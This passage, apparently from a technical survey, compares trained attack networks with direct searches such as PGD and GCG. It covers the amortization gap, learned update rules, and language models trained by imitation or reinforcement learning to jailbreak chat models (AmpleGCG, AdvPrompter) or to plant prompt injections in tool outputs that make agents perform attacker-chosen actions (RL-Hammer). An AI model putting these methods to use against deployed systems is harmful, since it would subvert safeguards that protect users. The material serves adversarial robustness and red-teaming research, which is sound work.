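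A better comparison is with another baseline in the same paper, a method by Song and colleagues that searches directly for noise that makes a GAN draw a misclassified image. Like AT-GAN, it has no pixel limit. On the four MNIST classifiers trained against iterative attacks, the search succeeded 44.5% to 87.8% of the time, and AT-GAN 90.0% to 99.7%. On images of clothing, AT-GAN had the higher success rate in 13 of 16 cases. The search also took at least two and a half minutes to produce 1,000 images, while AT-GAN, once trained, took 0.2 seconds. These results count against the idea that trained attackers are always weaker, though the search was itself restricted by a penalty for moving far from its starting noise.

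### Comparisons at an equal budget

An early comparison, *Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017), favored a small trained network over FGSM. The network received an MNIST digit and its correct label, and both attacks could change each pixel by up to 5% of its full range. On an undefended classifier, FGSM caused errors on 44.6% of digits and the network on 69.7%. On a classifier hardened against gradient attacks, FGSM caused errors on 2.5% and the network on 49.8%. However, FGSM is a weak baseline, and the second result mostly shows that a classifier can learn to resist single-step gradient attacks while remaining easy to fool in other ways.

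Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, made a more demanding comparison on CIFAR-10. Their attackers learn a distribution of perturbations for each image and draw attacks from it. Training maximizes

average loss of the attacks drawn + λ × entropy of the distribution

where entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. Unlike the objectives described so far, this one directly rewards variety.

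Dong and colleagues built three versions. The first directly optimizes a separate distribution for each image. It finds a mean and a spread for every pixel value, draws random numbers from that distribution, and squashes them to fit the perturbation budget. The second amortizes this process by training one network to output the means and spreads for any image. The third trains a network to turn an image and 64 random numbers directly into a perturbation, which allows more complicated distributions.

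They tested all three against 20-step PGD with the same budget of 8/255, and trained new attack networks for each target. The table gives the target's accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| How the target was trained | PGD, 20 steps | Separate distribution per image | Network giving means and spreads | Network with random input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.24% | 9.83% |
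| Against PGD | 50.03% | 49.97% | 50.46% | 50.36% |
| Against separate distributions | 52.18% | 51.96% | 52.71% | 52.82% |
| Against the network giving means and spreads | 51.95% | 51.62% | 52.85% | 52.72% |
| Against the network with random input | 52.28% | 51.46% | 52.76% | 52.48% |

The trained networks were weaker than PGD on every target. On the undefended classifier, they left more than 9% of images correctly classified, while PGD left none. On the defended classifiers, they were behind by only 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. Separate distributions for each image did slightly better than PGD on all four defended targets, so the shortfall comes from using one network for every image rather than from using distributions.

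The result on the undefended classifier may overstate the problem. AdvGAN fooled a similar undefended CIFAR-10 classifier 99.3% of the time at the same budget, even though it had to produce a chosen label, which is harder. Dong and colleagues' networks were trained with a different loss, whose entropy term rewarded variety even when it made some attacks weaker. However, they also had an advantage over AdvGAN, because they received two of the target's gradients for each image at attack time.

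In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) also found a small difference, and which attack was stronger depended on how many steps PGD ran. They trained an attack network together with a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 49.68% under that network's attacks, 51.17% under PGD with 20 steps and 47.72% under PGD with 100 steps. A second, more elaborate trained attacker was also stronger than 20-step PGD and weaker than 100-step PGD.

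None of these papers compares its attack network with AutoAttack. Croce and Hein found that Auto-PGD generally beats PGD with a fixed step size, so a network that matches 20-step PGD is probably still weaker than Auto-PGD. Dong and colleagues ran six direct attacks and counted an image as misclassified if any of them succeeded. This lowered the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy to 48.26%, about two points below its accuracy against either attack network.

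The speed advantage is much clearer. *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) compared attack networks with PGD and FGSM on the same graphics processor and found that the networks were faster and needed less memory. Even FGSM has to pass gradients back through the target once, but a small attack network does not. Networks that also take the target's gradients as input lose part of this advantage.

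### Classifiers trained against an attack network

Adversarial training offers a second way to judge an attacker. A classifier trained only on one attacker's output learns to resist the attacks that attacker produces. Researchers can then run PGD against the classifier to search for other attacks. If PGD breaks the classifier easily, the attacker must have missed many effective attacks.

The training problem looks like the one Mądry and colleagues set out, except that the inner search is over the weights of one attack network:

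min over θ, max over w, of the average of L(θ, x + g_w(x), y)

In practice, the classifier and the attack network update their weights either in turn or at the same time. Baluja and Fischer had proposed a similar method that would use a set of attack networks and replace them as the classifier learned to resist them. They expected the variety to make classifiers more robust, but left the experiment to future work.

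Hamm and Mehra trained a classifier against their attack network on MNIST. Its error rate was 5.8% under FGSM, which it had never trained on. A classifier trained against gradient attacks did much worse against the attack network, with an error rate of 49.8%. On CIFAR-10, however, gradient attacks were very effective against classifiers trained on the network's attacks.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 show how complete that failure can be. The table compares their results with Dong and colleagues'. Both used a budget of about 8/255.

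| Experiment | Classifier trained against | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – |
| | Network that sees only the image | 94.53% | 0.01% | – |
| | Network that also sees one gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% |
| | Network that sees two gradients in turn | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% |
| Dong and colleagues | FGSM | 93.80% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
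| | PGD | 86.91% | 50.03% | 49.40% |
| | Jiang and colleagues' method, re-run | 88.15% | 48.55% | 47.14% |
| | Network giving means and spreads | 87.82% | 51.95% | 51.26% |
| | Network with random input | 88.00% | 52.28% | 51.23% |

Training against a network that takes only the image as input gave almost no protection. The classifier's accuracy under PGD was 0.01%, about the same as after training against FGSM. This may be because the classifier had apparently learned to resist the attack network without changing much. Robust classifiers usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images, but this one scored 94.53%, close to the 95.22% that a poster by Jiang and colleagues gives for an ordinary classifier. AdvGAN also takes only the image as input, and it fooled an undefended classifier almost every time, so a high success rate on undefended classifiers is poor evidence that an attacker would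 be strong against a classifier that adapts to it.

Once the attack network also received gradients, the classifiers became about as robust as those trained against PGD. Jiang and colleagues reported that their classifiers were more robust than PGD-trained ones, but this result is uncertain. They took their figure for PGD training from earlier work by Mądry and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues got a better result from their own PGD training. Dong and colleagues also could not reproduce Jiang and colleagues' results with the published settings. When they re-ran the method with their own settings, the classifier was 2.3 percentage points less robust than their PGD-trained one under 100 steps of PGD.

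Dong and colleagues' method outperformed PGD training by about 1.8 points, even though its attack networks were slightly weaker than PGD in the direct comparison. The re-run of Jiang and colleagues' method used the same kind of attack network but looked for one attack per image instead of a distribution, and it scored about four points lower. The likeliest explanation is the variety of the attacks. When Dong and colleagues increased λ, the attacks became more spread out and the classifiers generally became more robust, though robustness fell again when λ was too large. An attacker can therefore be a little weaker than PGD and still be at least as useful to train against.

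The benefit was small, however, and training the classifier better removed most of it. Researchers had found that PGD training works better if it stops early and uses a suitable weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. With those settings, PGD training gave 54.20% accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack, and training against the two attack networks gave 54.58% and 54.43%. The time saving was larger, as each pass through the training data took a little over half as long with Dong and colleagues' attack networks as with PGD.

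## Why one network falls short of many separate searches

The attack networks that Dong and colleagues trained were weaker than PGD because one set of weights had to produce the attacks for all images. How far such a network falls short of the best attack depends on what it can represent, how well it was trained and how closely new inputs resemble its training data. Direct optimizers also fall short of the best attack, and a trained network is stronger than a direct optimizer when it falls short by less.

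### The amortization gap in a small example

Let V*(x) be the highest score that any attack within the budget can reach on input x:

V*(x) = max over d of L(x, d)

The amortization gap is the trained attacker's average shortfall from that score:

amortization gap = average over x of [ V*(x) − L(x, g_w(x)) ]

A small example shows how sharing can cause a shortfall. Suppose two images have ten pixel values each, and the target's loss near each image is linear in those values, with a slope of +1 or −1 for each. The two images' slopes match in sign for six of the values and differ for the other four. The attacker may change each value by at most e.

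A separate attack on either image moves every value by e in the direction of its slope and gains 10e. A single perturbation applied to both images can gain 6e on each from the six values where the slopes agree. On the other four, any gain on one image is an equal loss on the other, so the two gains add up to at most 12e, an average of 6e per image.

If an attack needs a gain of 8e to succeed, two successes would require a total of 16e, so the shared perturbation can succeed on one image at most:

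| Attack | Gain on first image | Gain on second image | Average | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbations | 10e | 10e | 10e | 2 |
| Shared, ignoring the four disputed values | 6e | 6e | 6e | 0 |
| Shared, with the disputed values set for the first image | 10e | 2e | 6e | 1 |

The two shared perturbations have the same average score, so training on the average doesn't favor the one that succeeds.

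The compromise gets worse as more images share the perturbation, unless their slopes are related. With 100 images whose slopes have random signs, the best shared perturbation gains only about 0.8e on average, and it should gain nothing on any new image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' shared perturbations worked on most new images, so the slopes of real classifiers must agree across images more often than they would by chance.

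A network that can tell the two images apart avoids the compromise, because it can output a different perturbation for each and gain 10e on both. Sharing weights is therefore less restrictive than sharing a perturbation. But the network has to infer the right signs from its input, and the slopes depend on the target's weights as well as on the image. This is especially hard when the target keeps changing, as it does in adversarial training. That may be why Jiang and colleagues' image-only network gave almost no protection, while their networks that also received gradients gave about as much as PGD.

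### Capacity, training and generalization

Three things can go wrong for a network that trains on a limited set of inputs, and its gap on new inputs is the sum of three parts:

- **Limited capacity:** the average of V*(x) on the training inputs, minus the highest average score that any weights could reach there.
- **Imperfect training:** that highest average score, minus the one that the trained weights actually reach.
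- **Failure to generalize:** the gap on new inputs, minus the gap on the training inputs.

Usage varies. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026), for instance, uses "amortization gap" only for the first part and calls the second the "optimization gap".

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, prove a version of this for networks that attack classifiers of time series, such as records of power use. Their theorem bounds the shortfall by the sum of a capacity error and a training error. The third part doesn't appear because the theorem concerns the average over all inputs. They also assume that a large enough network can come as close as desired to the best perturbation for every input, which would let the capacity error approach zero.

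That assumption is questionable. Baronov and colleagues justify it with theorems about how well networks approximate functions, but the standard versions apply to continuous functions, and the best perturbation may not be a continuous function of the image. Mądry and colleagues found many peaks of nearly equal height around a single image, in almost unrelated directions, so a tiny change to the image could make a distant peak the highest. A network doesn't have to follow the highest peak, but it does have to find a good one that moves predictably from image to image. According to Amos, networks that never evaluate the objective work best when solutions are predictable and have at most thousands of dimensions. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has about 150,000 dimensions.

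### Measurements from variational inference

The idea of an amortization gap comes from variational inference, a family of methods for estimating the hidden causes of data. Its best-known use in deep learning is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The decoder turns a short list of hidden numbers into data, such as an image of a digit. Training it requires estimating, for each image, which hidden numbers probably produced that image. Optimizing each estimate separately takes a long time, so a second network, the encoder, learns to produce an estimate for any image in a single pass. A trained attacker replaces separate searches in the same way, but the encoder's errors are easier to measure.

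Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, discarded the encoder's estimate for an image and optimized a new one until it stopped improving. The table gives the difference between the two, the amortization gap, in nats (a unit of log-probability), and the third column gives that gap's share of the total error. The rest of the error arises because the estimates have to take a simple Gaussian form, which separate optimization can't avoid either.

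| Images | Amortization gap | Share of total error | Gap with a larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.34 | 48% | 1.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4.22 | 58% | 3.09 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified colors | 37.47 | 72% | – |

The gap was largest on the most complicated images. These figures come from training images, so they include errors from limited capacity and imperfect training but not from poor generalization. The larger encoders were trained with different decoders, so the last column is hard to interpret. Cremer and colleagues avoided this problem by using one fixed decoder. An encoder with no hidden layers had a gap of 43.22 nats, and adding a series of flexible transformations to its output cut this to 12.86.

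A network's capacity depends on its design as well as its size. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analyzes an encoder that averages its descriptions of n data points, which discards information needed to estimate uncertainty. With this design, the gap shrank roughly as n^−0.81. When the encoder also averaged products of the features, which preserves that information, it shrank as n^−1.75. An attack network with an unsuitable design could have a similar problem that extra parameters wouldn't fix.

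Larger encoders, however, can overfit. Cremer and colleagues found that on Fashion-MNIST images held back from training, the encoder overfitted more than the decoder, and the larger encoder's estimates were worse than those of a smaller encoder with flexible transformations. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) isolated this effect in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*. They trained a VAE on digits for 1,000 passes through the data, and its score on test images got steadily worse. They then froze the decoder at various points and trained a fresh encoder on the test images. With this encoder, the test score barely worsened over the same period. Most of the overfitting was therefore in the encoder, and Zhang and colleagues reduced it by also training the encoder on images generated by the decoder. A trained attacker should similarly benefit from training on extra inputs.

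Restricting the encoder can also help. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) added random noise to the encoder's input during training, which forces it to give similar estimates for similar images. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, the best such encoder outputs a weighted average of the ideal estimates for the training images, with the nearest images weighted most. The noise reduced the encoder's total error on new images from 8.54 to 6.34 nats for MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 for silhouettes of objects. For handwritten characters from many alphabets, the error rose slightly, from 12.03 to 12.56. The full VAE fitted new images better on all three datasets.

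Amortization can therefore act as a regularizer, a restriction that worsens the fit to the training data but improves results on new data. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, part of the benefit was a better decoder, which learned from the encoder's estimates. An attack on a fixed target has no equivalent of the decoder, but an attack network could still generalize better if its design prevented it from fitting every training input perfectly.

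### When a trained attacker wins

Let S(x) be the score that a direct optimizer actually reaches on x. Its search error is the average of V*(x) − S(x). The lead of direct optimization over the trained attacker is then

average of [ S(x) − L(x, g_w(x)) ]
= average of [ V*(x) − L(x, g_w(x)) ] − average of [ V*(x) − S(x) ]
= amortization gap − search error

The trained attacker wins whenever the search error is larger than the amortization gap. The identity also holds for success rates, if L is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails. V*(x) cancels out, so researchers can measure the lead without knowing the best possible attack, but they can't tell from the lead alone how good either attacker is.

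We can at least partly separate the two errors in a few of the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier. PGD fooled Dong and colleagues' undefended classifier on every image, so PGD's search error was zero. Its whole lead over the two attack networks, 9.2 and 9.8 percentage points, was therefore amortization gap. AdvGAN's gap on a similar classifier was at most 0.7 points, so a gap this large isn't inevitable.

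On the classifier that Dong and colleagues trained against PGD, PGD led the better network by only 0.3 points because both missed about the same number of images that could be broken. The network's amortization gap was still at least 2.1 points, and PGD's search error at least 1.8, because a combination of six direct attacks broke more images than either did alone.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 changed only its search error, which fell by 3.5 points. This was enough for PGD to outperform their attack network, which had beaten it at 20 steps.

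Baronov and colleagues' time-series experiments include larger reversals. They attacked nine combinations of dataset and classifier with iterative FGSM, a method similar to PGD, run for ten steps. They also tested two versions of their attack network, one that outputs the whole perturbation at once and one that builds it up over several passes. Iterative FGSM changed more of the classifier's answers than either version in six of the nine cases. In one of the other three, the trained attacker led by only 0.4 points, or one or two time series.

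A trained attacker's largest advantage was on a dataset of household power use, where the better version changed 67.4% of one classifier's answers and iterative FGSM changed 11.3%. Single-step FGSM changed 36.1% with the same budget, so the iterative search must have gone badly wrong. These comparisons somewhat favor the networks, because Baronov and colleagues tried several attack-network designs and reported the best result for each case.

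They also trained networks to copy the perturbations that iterative FGSM had found, and argued that a perfect copy can't beat its teacher. In two cases, however, the best copy beat iterative FGSM. The identity allows this because, when the teacher has a search error, an imperfect copy may produce a better attack, particularly if the teacher's mistakes differ from input to input and the network learns only what those mistakes have in common.

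On language models, direct search has left much more room for a trained attacker to do better. For at least 34% of the exact strings on Llama 2, a working suffix existed but GCG failed to find it, so a trained attacker with an amortization gap below 34 points would have beaten GCG on that task.

### Refining a trained attacker's proposal

One way to close the gap is to start a direct search from the network's output. If the search keeps the best attack it finds, the result can't score lower than the network's proposal. Researchers in variational inference had already tried this. Cremer and colleagues describe how Krishnan and colleagues improved training by optimizing the encoder's estimate for each image.

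*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Given a source image and a target image, the attacker makes small changes to the source so that the model describes it as if it were the target. The attacker can't see inside the victim model, so it works with other image networks, called surrogates. The attack succeeds if a language model judges the victim's captions for the altered image and the target to be similar enough.

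Shahgir and colleagues trained an attack network called SPARK on 50,400 pairs of images from 800 ImageNet classes. The network runs four times on each new pair, adjusting the previous run's perturbation each time, and doesn't use the surrogates' gradients during an attack. They compared SPARK with PRAFAttack, a strong direct attack on the same surrogates, and then used SPARK's output in place of PRAFAttack's random starting point. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The table gives average success rates on six victim models, with 300 steps of direct search in the last two columns.

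| Test images | SPARK alone | PRAFAttack, random start | PRAFAttack, SPARK start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the 800 training classes | 53.4% | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| 200 other ImageNet classes | 40.8% | 58.8% | 66.6% |
| ObjectNet, a different collection of photographs | 19.9% | 43.0% | 52.0% |

SPARK alone was weaker than PRAFAttack, but it needed about 150 times less computation per image, not counting training. Its success rate fell by 12.6 points on unseen classes, while PRAFAttack's fell by only 2.8, so most of SPARK's drop is probably a failure to generalize. SPARK also outperformed MPCAttack, another direct attack, on familiar classes (53.4% to 48.5%), but did worse than it on unseen ones (40.8% to 44.7%).

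SPARK was an equally useful starting point on unfamiliar images. It raised PRAFAttack's success rate by 7.4 points on familiar classes, 7.8 on unseen classes and 9.0 on ObjectNet. Evidently, a proposal that is too weak to succeed by itself can still be close to a good attack.

The trained start also saved steps. After 50 steps from SPARK's proposal, PRAFAttack reached a 63.4% success rate, more than it reached in 300 steps from a random start. With 600 steps, it reached 70.2% from the trained start and 66.8% from the random one. It isn't clear whether the trained start eventually leads to better attacks or only reaches the same success rate sooner. Its advantage fell from 7.4 points at 300 steps to 3.4 at 600, and according to Shahgir and colleagues, PRAFAttack keeps improving after 1,000 steps.

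These success rates are also harder to interpret because they come from victim models that neither attacker used in its search. The trained start may have led to higher scores on the surrogates, or to perturbations that happened to work better on other models. An experiment by Shahgir and colleagues shows that an attacker can improve in one of these ways without improving in the other. They replaced the single network that SPARK runs four times with four separate networks, raising the parameter count from 9.8 million to 39.1 million. The larger version had lower training and validation loss, but its success rate on the victims fell from 53.4% to 50.8%. As with Shu and colleagues' encoders, a more restricted network gave better results outside the setting it was trained in.

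Starting PRAFAttack from SPARK's output also helped in settings SPARK wasn't trained for. When PRAFAttack used five surrogates, this start raised its average success rate on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon from 48.8% to 53.2%, even though SPARK was trained with only three. SPARK adapted less well to a different perturbation budget. Shrinking its perturbations to fit a budget of 8/255 gave a success rate of at most 5.3%, whereas a new network trained for that budget reached 22.1%, close to PRAFAttack's 22.5%. Starting PRAFAttack from the new network's output raised its success rate to 25.4%.

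### Learning the update rule

A search can also use a network at every step. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) proposed this for VAEs in *Iterative Amortized Inference*. In a small example with two latent variables, they showed that an ordinary encoder got close to the best estimate in one pass, but gradient ascent eventually got closer. They therefore trained a network that repeatedly takes the current estimate and its gradient and outputs a better estimate. These networks outperformed ordinary encoders on several image and text datasets.

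For attacks, the corresponding update is

d ← project( d + α × g_w(gradient of L at d, other information) )

PGD is the special case where g_w outputs the sign of the gradient. If the network can represent that function, limited capacity can't make it weaker than PGD, although poor training or poor generalization still can. The network also has to learn less about each image. In the example with ten pixel values, it could get the disputed signs from the gradient instead of predicting them, but it loses much of the speed of a trained attacker.

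*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) tested a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. On image classifiers trained with four defenses, its attacks had a higher loss than those of hand-designed methods throughout the first ten steps, with the largest lead at the start. Although the network was trained only on ten-step attacks, its 40-step attacks were about as strong as 100-step PGD attacks.

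Such networks can be difficult to train. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) points out that training has to send error signals back through the projection. The projection cuts any update that exceeds the budget to the same value however large it is, so the signal is zero and the network learns nothing from that pixel. Training can also be unstable. The paper therefore uses PGD's update rule as a prior to guide its recurrent network, because PGD already works fairly well against many defenses.

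In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Jaeckle and Kumar gave their network, AdvGNN, more information about the target. AdvGNN has one node for every neuron in the target, and the nodes are connected as the neurons are. Each node receives the current gradient, limits on its neuron's values within the budget, and the solution to a simplified version of the attack problem. The network outputs a direction in which to change the image. Jaeckle and Kumar proved that, with suitable weights, AdvGNN can reproduce PGD exactly. They trained it to raise the loss over 40 steps, with earlier steps counting more.

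Their test measures search error unusually well. For each CIFAR-10 image, they ran a compute-intensive PGD search to find the smallest perturbation budget at which an attack still worked, then set that as the image's budget. A successful attack therefore exists for every image, so a method's failure rate equals its search error. Each method, including a baseline that used PGD with momentum, had 100 seconds per image.

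| Target | PGD, failures | PGD with momentum, failures | AdvGNN, failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network used to train AdvGNN | 83.0% | 27.1% | 9.4% |
| Wider network, not used in training | 75.4% | 20.5% | 18.5% |
| Deeper network, after 15 minutes of extra training | 80.5% | 47.9% | 43.2% |

On the network used to train AdvGNN, PGD took an average of 87 seconds per image, PGD with momentum took 40, and AdvGNN took 14, counting each failure as the full 100 seconds.

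Momentum accounts for most of AdvGNN's improvement over PGD. It reduced failures by 56 points on the first network, and AdvGNN reduced them by another 18. On the other two networks, AdvGNN's advantage over momentum was only 2 and 5 points, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the first. The advantage carried over better to those two networks in an easier test, with slightly larger budgets and a limit of 20 seconds. There, AdvGNN had at least 98% fewer failures than every other method on the first network and over 65% fewer on the other two.

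The comparison with plain PGD is also somewhat unfair, because Jaeckle and Kumar used PGD to set the budgets, making them barely large enough for a long PGD search to succeed. AdvGNN also uses information about the target's neurons that neither baseline uses, so its advantage doesn't come from learning alone. Jaeckle and Kumar didn't compare AdvGNN with AutoAttack.

More recent attack networks keep the repeated steps but receive no gradients during an attack. In Shahgir and colleagues' experiments, a version of SPARK that ran only once succeeded 42.2% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the version that ran four times. The extra computation alone doesn't explain this difference, since a wider network that ran once and used about as much computation as the four runs reached only 43.7%. Baronov and colleagues' results were less consistent. Their iterative network did better than the single-pass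 version in four of the nine cases and worse in five. In one case, its success rate was 53%, compared with 97% for the single-pass network.

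## Language models trained to write attacks

An image attack network learns from gradients that pass from the target's loss, through the altered image, into the network's weights. This doesn't work directly when the attacker is a language model, because it writes by choosing discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through those choices. Researchers instead train these attackers by imitation or reinforcement learning. With imitation, the attacker learns to reproduce attacks that a search has already found. With reinforcement learning, it writes its own attacks and learns to favor the kinds that succeed. Imitation has worked well on older models that GCG could already break. Reinforcement learning has broken much stronger models, but only where researchers found a way to give the attacker its first successes.

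### Learning from GCG's suffixes

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) showed that GCG discards many suffixes that work because it keeps only the one with the lowest loss. The lowest-loss suffix succeeded on 20% of 30 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. At least one of the suffixes GCG tested during its search worked on 77% of the requests, and those requests had an average of about 12,300 working suffixes each.

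The loss is a poor guide because it adds up the errors on all the tokens of the desired opening. A suffix can have a low total loss even though the first token is still unlikely. The model then begins with an apology and usually goes on to refuse.

Liao and Sun used the discarded suffixes as training data. They ran GCG on 445 requests, removed every suffix that failed either of two automated judges, and kept the 318 requests that had working suffixes for both Llama 2 and another model, Vicuna 7B. They then trained a copy of Llama 2 7B, which they called AmpleGCG, to maximize

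average over pairs (x, s) of log π_w(s | x)

where π_w(s | x) is the probability that the attacker, with weights w, writes suffix s after reading request x. The target doesn't appear in this formula, so it affects the training only through the choice of suffixes. After training, AmpleGCG writes many suffixes for each new request, using a sampling method that penalizes suffixes for resembling one another.

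The table shows results for 100 new requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. An attack succeeds on a request if any of its suffixes works. The times for AmpleGCG exclude the time spent training it.

| Attack | Suffixes tried per request | Success rate | Time for all 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate searches | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG, separate searches, every suffix tested | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
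| GCG, one shared search | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| GCG, one shared search, best suffix from each step | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |
| AmpleGCG | 257 | 99% | 7 minutes |

The separate searches look worse here than they are, because Liao and Sun picked 56 of the 100 requests from those on which separate searches had already failed. On the other 44, the separate searches succeeded 16 times if we count every suffix. AmpleGCG's 99% success rate also depends on trying many suffixes, since only about 11 of its 200 worked on a typical request.

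The shared search is a better comparison. With 257 tries each, it succeeded on 94% of requests and AmpleGCG on 99%. The shared search took 6 hours, and its suffixes can be reused on new requests without further searching. AmpleGCG's training data took far longer to produce. At 1.2 hours per request, the 445 searches on Llama 2 alone would have taken about 540 hours. So most of AmpleGCG's lead over ordinary GCG comes from sharing suffixes between requests and trying many of them, which doesn't require a trained network. The network was more useful on a second set of requests with different topics and phrasing, where it succeeded on 99% with 200 suffixes, while the 257 shared suffixes succeeded on 80%.

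A model trained to imitate the results of a search shares many of the search's limitations. AmpleGCG writes the same kind of gibberish as GCG, and collecting its training data requires white-box access to a model. If the judges wrongly mark a suffix as successful, the attacker is trained on a failed attack. Its training data also contains no working suffixes for requests where the search failed.

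AmpleGCG broke 96% of the 56 requests on which the separate searches had failed, using 100 suffixes for each. Liao and Sun attribute this to the network having learned how suffixes depend on requests. Part of the reason may be that a suffix that works for one request often works for another, so a network trained on all of them can reuse it. The shared suffixes broke 80% of the same requests. Filtering by success also keeps the search's worst mistakes out of the training data. Baronov and colleagues' networks sometimes beat the attack they copied without this filtering.

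### Alternating between search and training

AmpleGCG's search finishes before its training starts, so the attacker can't help find better examples. AdvPrompter, which Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues introduced in 2024 (Amos, who wrote the tutorial on amortized optimization, was one of them), alternates between the two. In the search phase, it looks for a suffix s that minimizes

−log p(desired opening | x, s) + λ × (how unlikely s is as ordinary text)

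The attacker proposes likely next tokens, and the search keeps those that give the lowest total. In the training phase, the attacker learns to write the suffixes that the search found, so the next search starts from better proposals.

The search needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients, and the second term makes the suffixes readable. However, AdvPrompter still has the same indirect goal as GCG, which is to get the target to begin its response compliantly. The search also considers only tokens suggested by the attacker model, so it is unlikely to find the strange suffixes that GCG does.

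### Reinforcement learning and its update

Reinforcement learning needs no examples of working attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents an early version. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the approach works: one language model writes attacks, the target replies, and an evaluator decides whether each attack succeeded. The simplest option is to write many attacks and keep the successful ones. One can also use the evaluator's verdicts to train the attacker, through imitation or reinforcement learning.

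The usual objective is to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π_w, π_ref)

where x is the attacker's goal, y is an attack that the attacker writes for it, and r(x, y) is the judge's score. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the attacker has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the model it started as, by averaging log[π_w(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the attacks it writes. The penalty discourages the attacker from drifting into repetitive or meaningless text, and a larger β holds it closer to its starting point.

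The attacker can improve without any gradient from the target, because of a standard identity:

gradient of the average reward = average of [ r(x, y) × gradient of log π_w(y | x) ]

The right-hand side contains only the score and the attacker's own probabilities. This makes reinforcement learning a black-box method, like Indirect Harmfulness Optimization. Most recent attackers use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works like this:

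1. Choose a goal x and have the attacker write a group of K attacks for it.
2. Try each attack on the target and record the scores r₁ to r_K.
3. Give each attack an advantage, which is its score relative to the rest of the group: A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Change the weights so that attacks with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
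5. Limit the size of the change. If ρ_i is the attack's new probability divided by its probability when the attacker wrote it, the training maximizes the smaller of ρ_i × A_i and clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i. An attack that has already become more likely by a factor of 1 + ε brings no further gain.
6. Apply the KL penalty, then write new attacks with the updated weights.

Suppose one attack in a group of eight succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. The update pushes strongly toward the one attack that worked. If four of the eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of only 1, and each failure gets −1.

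### When every attack fails

If all eight attacks fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The attacker learns nothing from the judge, however many of its failures were close. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attack on a goal has probability s of succeeding, the chance of an informative group is

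1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With eight attacks per group, this is 99% when s is 50%, about 8% when s is 1%, and less than 0.1% when s is 0.01%. GCG doesn't have this problem, because its loss changes a little with each token even when no suffix works. An attacker that sees only success or failure doesn't get this gradual feedback, so against a well-defended model it may use up its whole query budget without learning anything.

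### An easy target alongside the hard one

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* with RL-Hammer, an attacker that writes prompt injections. It targets agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, and hides the injection in text that a tool returns. A program checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's chosen action with the right details. When trained with plain GRPO, the attacker succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, but its success rate stayed near zero against defended and commercial models.

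Their main solution was to try every attack on an easy target and a hard one during training. The reward is

- 1 if the attack works on both,
- α if it works only on the hard target,
- 1 − α if it works only on the easy target,
- 0 if it works on neither,

with α between 0 and 1. At first nearly all the reward comes from the easy target, but some of the attacks it favors also work on the hard one. Training on the easy target first and switching later didn't work, because by then the attacker had settled on attacks that suited only that target.

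The table gives success rates on 100 cases that Wen and colleagues kept out of training. Llama 3.1 8B is both the attacker and the easy target.

| Target | Attacker before training | Trained on the easy target only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 0% | 83% |
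| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 13% | 77% |

For GPT-5, training also included a third target, GPT-5 mini. The agents in this benchmark have only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants, which makes attacks easier. In AgentDojo, a more realistic benchmark, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The maximum was well below 100%, because the agents carried out the attacker's instruction only 63% and 40% of the time, respectively, even when Wen and colleagues presented it as coming from the user.

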